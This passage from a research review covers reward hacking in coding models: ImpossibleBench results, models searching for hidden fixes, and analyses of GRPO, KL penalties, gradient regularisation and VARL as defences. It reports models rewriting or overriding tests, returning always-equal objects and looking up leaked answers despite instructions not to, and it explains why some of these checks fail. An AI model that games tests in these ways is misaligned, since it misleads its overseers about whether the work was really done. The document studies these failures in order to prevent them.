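*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured tampering by altering tests to contradict the written task. The models were told to follow the task and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of tasks based on real software projects, but 2.9 per cent of a matching set based on short programming puzzles. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

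Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them but not from cheating in subtler ways. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

Models also try to look up the answer. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 tasks from three large open-source projects. The real fixes were public, but Gui had removed them from the test machine and blocked internet access. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history first and sometimes went on to search the rest of the machine.

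Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but the experiment covered only finished models, not their training. Gui's most serious category of search also includes listing the installed software libraries, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons.

Developers have seen the same behaviour during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes agents that obtained a published fix and built their own patch from it. The model's developers cleaned up the training environments but later found many routes to the answer that they had missed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also describes clean-up as insufficient, because models find shortcuts that are hard to anticipate as they improve. In that case, the developers added a monitor that checks where the model gets its information during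 training and corrects the reward when a success looks suspicious.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, some by breaking unstated constraints. They conclude that training on internet-scale data has not solved the problem and can make it worse.

### How much an expert solution counts

Several methods mix expert solutions into reinforcement learning so that the model can learn from problems it never solves by itself. Most language-model training of this kind has no critic to rate individual actions. The common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares whole attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

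$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, add an expert solution to the group. Their method, LUFFY, uses one expert solution and seven of the model's own attempts. The expert in their experiments was a stronger language model, DeepSeek-R1, and they kept only the solutions that an automatic checker marked correct. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula gives these advantages:

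| Model attempts that pass | Expert solution and each passing attempt | Each failing attempt | Expert solution without dividing by std |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 |
| 3 of 7 | +1 | −1 | +0.50 |
| 6 of 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column matches Yan and colleagues' own runs, which left out the division.

Suppose the task is a programming problem and every passing attempt cheated. If three attempts cheat and four fail, the expert solution and the three cheats each get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces three examples of cheating and one of honest work. If all seven cheat, every advantage is zero, so the expert solution has no influence and the cheating persists.

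The expert solution's influence is weaker still at the level of single tokens. The full advantage initially weights the update to each token in the model's own attempts, but for each expert token LUFFY multiplies the advantage by $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for the token and $\gamma$ is 0.1. This factor never exceeds a quarter, although it gives low-probability tokens more weight than the simpler factor $p$ would.

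A reward with more than two levels could even train the model away from what the expert demonstrated. If a careful solution scores 0.9 and seven shortcuts score 1, the careful solution has an advantage of −2.65, and the formula gives the same figure however small the gap in scores. This update would make the demonstrated solution less likely, while a Q-filter would only stop the model from copying it.

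Yan and colleagues used mathematics problems with a checkable final answer, which offer few ways to cheat. The method worked as intended there, raising average scores on six benchmarks by 6.4 points over earlier reward-only methods. The same weighting would cause trouble with a reward that the model can exploit.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) presents Hybrid Post-Training, which samples eight attempts at a problem and calculates the share that pass. If the share is at or below a threshold, the model trains only on the expert solution, by cloning. Above the threshold, it trains only on its own attempts, by reinforcement learning. The threshold was 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for LLaMA.

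With a threshold of 0, a single cheat that passes turns off the expert solution and becomes the only attempt with a positive advantage. Suppose a model can't solve a problem without cheating, and cheats successfully on 10 per cent of attempts. At least one of eight attempts would then pass 57 per cent of the time, triggering the switch to reinforcement learning. At the LLaMA threshold, which takes three passes to exceed, the switch would happen only 4 per cent of the time.

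Lv and colleagues derive their method from an objective that combines reward with a fixed-strength penalty for departing from the demonstrations. That penalty would keep some pull towards the expert solution no matter how often the model passed, but the switch removes that pull. On the mathematics benchmarks, the method with the switch scored 52.7 on average, compared with 49.8 for LUFFY.

SRFT, a method described in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), keeps a cloning loss on the demonstrations and weights it by the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its choices are. A successful cheat would not directly switch that loss off, but the weight might still change if the model became confident in cheating. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) has the model continue from the opening part of an existing solution, so the demonstration affects where an attempt starts.

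### What a KL penalty preserves

Developers can also use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its fine-tuned version. Yan and colleagues set the penalty's strength to zero, and Huang and colleagues set it to 0.001. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for rewards based on fixed rules, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. The penalty slows training and doesn't always improve the result.

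At these strengths the penalty is also very weak. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats on one attempt in 100 at some problem. A model that always cheats on that problem has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the anchor. At a strength of 0.01, the penalty deducts 0.046 points, while passing earns a reward of 1. A strength of 0.3 would deduct 1.4 points, which is more than the reward, so constant cheating would no longer raise the score. But if the fine-tuned model also solves the problem honestly on one attempt in 100, learning to solve it every time would lose the same 1.4 points. The penalty depends on how rare a behaviour was, so it discourages a rare skill as much as an equally rare cheat.

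Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in *Countdown-Code* that makes cheating easy to count. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test. The reward is computed by running that test on that solution, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. Damani and colleagues trained an already fine-tuned model on this task with KL strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. It cheated on more than 96 per cent of problems at every strength.

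Damani and colleagues explain that the KL penalty applies to each token, while cheating is a property of the whole answer. A rewritten test reuses most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one, so its divergence can stay low. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher also stayed within a small KL budget. Damani and colleagues did not test penalty strengths above 0.01, so a stronger penalty might have reduced the cheating, though it would probably have reduced learning too.

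The penalty is more effective against cheating that looks strange. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics with a small language model as the judge. The judge had the right answers, but it could still give high marks to wrong ones full of brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows true accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that began at 37.5 per cent.

| Training | Language model as judge | Fixed rule checks the answer |
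|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The fine-tuned model assigns low probability to brackets and invented tags, which probably explains why the KL penalty helped so much with the judge. The penalty made almost no difference with the fixed rule, so a developer who tested it only on a reliable reward would see little reason to keep it.

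#### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, which replace the anchor with the current model at regular intervals. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between resets, and the anchor gradually stops representing the human examples. They show that the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as under a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$ towards the original anchor. With a penalty strength of 4, the hospital robot takes the ward route on 5 per cent of trips. This would rise to 13 per cent after two rounds and 53 per cent after four.

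Resets nevertheless improved results on summarising online posts. The table gives the share of summaries that a separate, larger reward model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | Fine-tuned only | Fixed anchor | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

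Weakening the penalty alone did not match these gains, so the looser tie to the original anchor can't explain them by itself. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to longer training between resets, which moves the model into regions where the training reward is more accurate. The larger reward model also supplied the labels for the training reward, so the trained model could have lost a limit that the larger reward model doesn't measure, and the scores would not have changed.

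#### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation removes the anchor and instead penalises the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A large gradient means a small change to the model would change its reward a lot, so the penalty favours flat regions, where similar models get similar rewards. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a learned judge is often wrong at sharp peaks, where an answer with an odd piece of formatting gets a high mark but a similar answer without it would not.

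GPT-4.1 Nano compared answers in a test on general instructions. A 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2 per cent of the comparisons when trained with gradient regularisation, 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither.

This approach is less promising for test tampering. A model that has replaced a test with one that always passes can reword its answer in many ways and still earn the full reward, which looks like a flat region where the reward is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour such regions, but say they know of no reward that has them. They did not test their method on Countdown-Code, whose reward may have such regions.

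### Rewarding answers that resemble the demonstrations

Damani and colleagues' own method, VARL, keeps the demonstrations in the reward throughout training. Like SafeQIL, it trains a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the learner's output. The reward is

$$R = \text{pass} \times D,$$

where "pass" is 1 or 0 and $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. Failing the tests still earns nothing, but a passing answer earns more if it looks like the demonstrations.

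If demonstrations contain a feature at rate $\rho$ and the model's answers contain it at rate $\pi$, a perfect discriminator gives that feature a score of $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$. Suppose 10 per cent of demonstrations contain a cheat, as in Damani and colleagues' data, and 96 per cent of the model's passing answers do. A cheat then scores 0.09 and an honest answer 0.96. In GRPO, this gives cheats a negative advantage whenever the group also contains enough honest passes, even if every attempt passes. But training can reinforce honest answers only if the model produces some.

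On Countdown-Code, VARL reduced cheating to 1 per cent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent. Cheating rose briefly about 30 steps into training and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. On the bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping edits about as small as the human ones.

The result depends on the discriminator's input. In bug fixing, Damani and colleagues gave it the problem, the faulty program and the fixed one, but not the model's reasoning. A model that found the published human fix and copied it would therefore get a high score, because its answer would be a human fix. The constraint in that case concerns how the model obtained the answer, and a collection of finished fixes doesn't record that.

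### Demonstrations that teach the shortcut

The hospital driver was careful on every trip, but the people who write training text are sometimes careless or dishonest. Programmers sometimes disable a failing test or hard-code an answer to meet a deadline. Developers also train models on solutions from other language models, which may have cheated too. A model that imitates these examples can learn the shortcuts that the designer wanted imitation to prevent.

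Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 Countdown-Code solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed its own test. About 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 solutions they kept were cheats, which the filter could not remove because they had passed the test.

Eight models trained on the reward without these examples, and only two learned to cheat. The other six could have used the same shortcut but got better at the arithmetic instead. Several of those six learned to cheat after fine-tuning on the examples. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on over 96 per cent of problems in the final evaluation, always by overriding the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat from the reward alone changed the numbers in the problem. Llama 3.1 8B saw the same examples and hardly ever cheated, so contaminated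 demonstrations don't always lead to cheating.

The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, cheats made up 3 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions before any of this training and 38 per cent afterwards.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the model's cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78 per cent of problems honestly. This was the best result of any remedy they tried. It shows that imitation can protect against a shortcut by making the model unlikely to try it. But someone has to identify the bad demonstrations first, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a large software project.

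Language models have an advantage over the robots because a designer can state a limit in words. On Zhong and colleagues' programming puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of tasks with a loose prompt. With a prompt to stop and report any faulty test, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent, but o3 still cheated on 33 per cent. Letting the model hand a task back to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger software tasks from 54 to 9 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

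All of those prompts, including the loose one, contained an instruction not to modify the tests. Training a model to follow stated rules or values before reinforcement learning has not reliably prevented cheating either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b still learned to cheat after such training when coding environments rewarded cheating.
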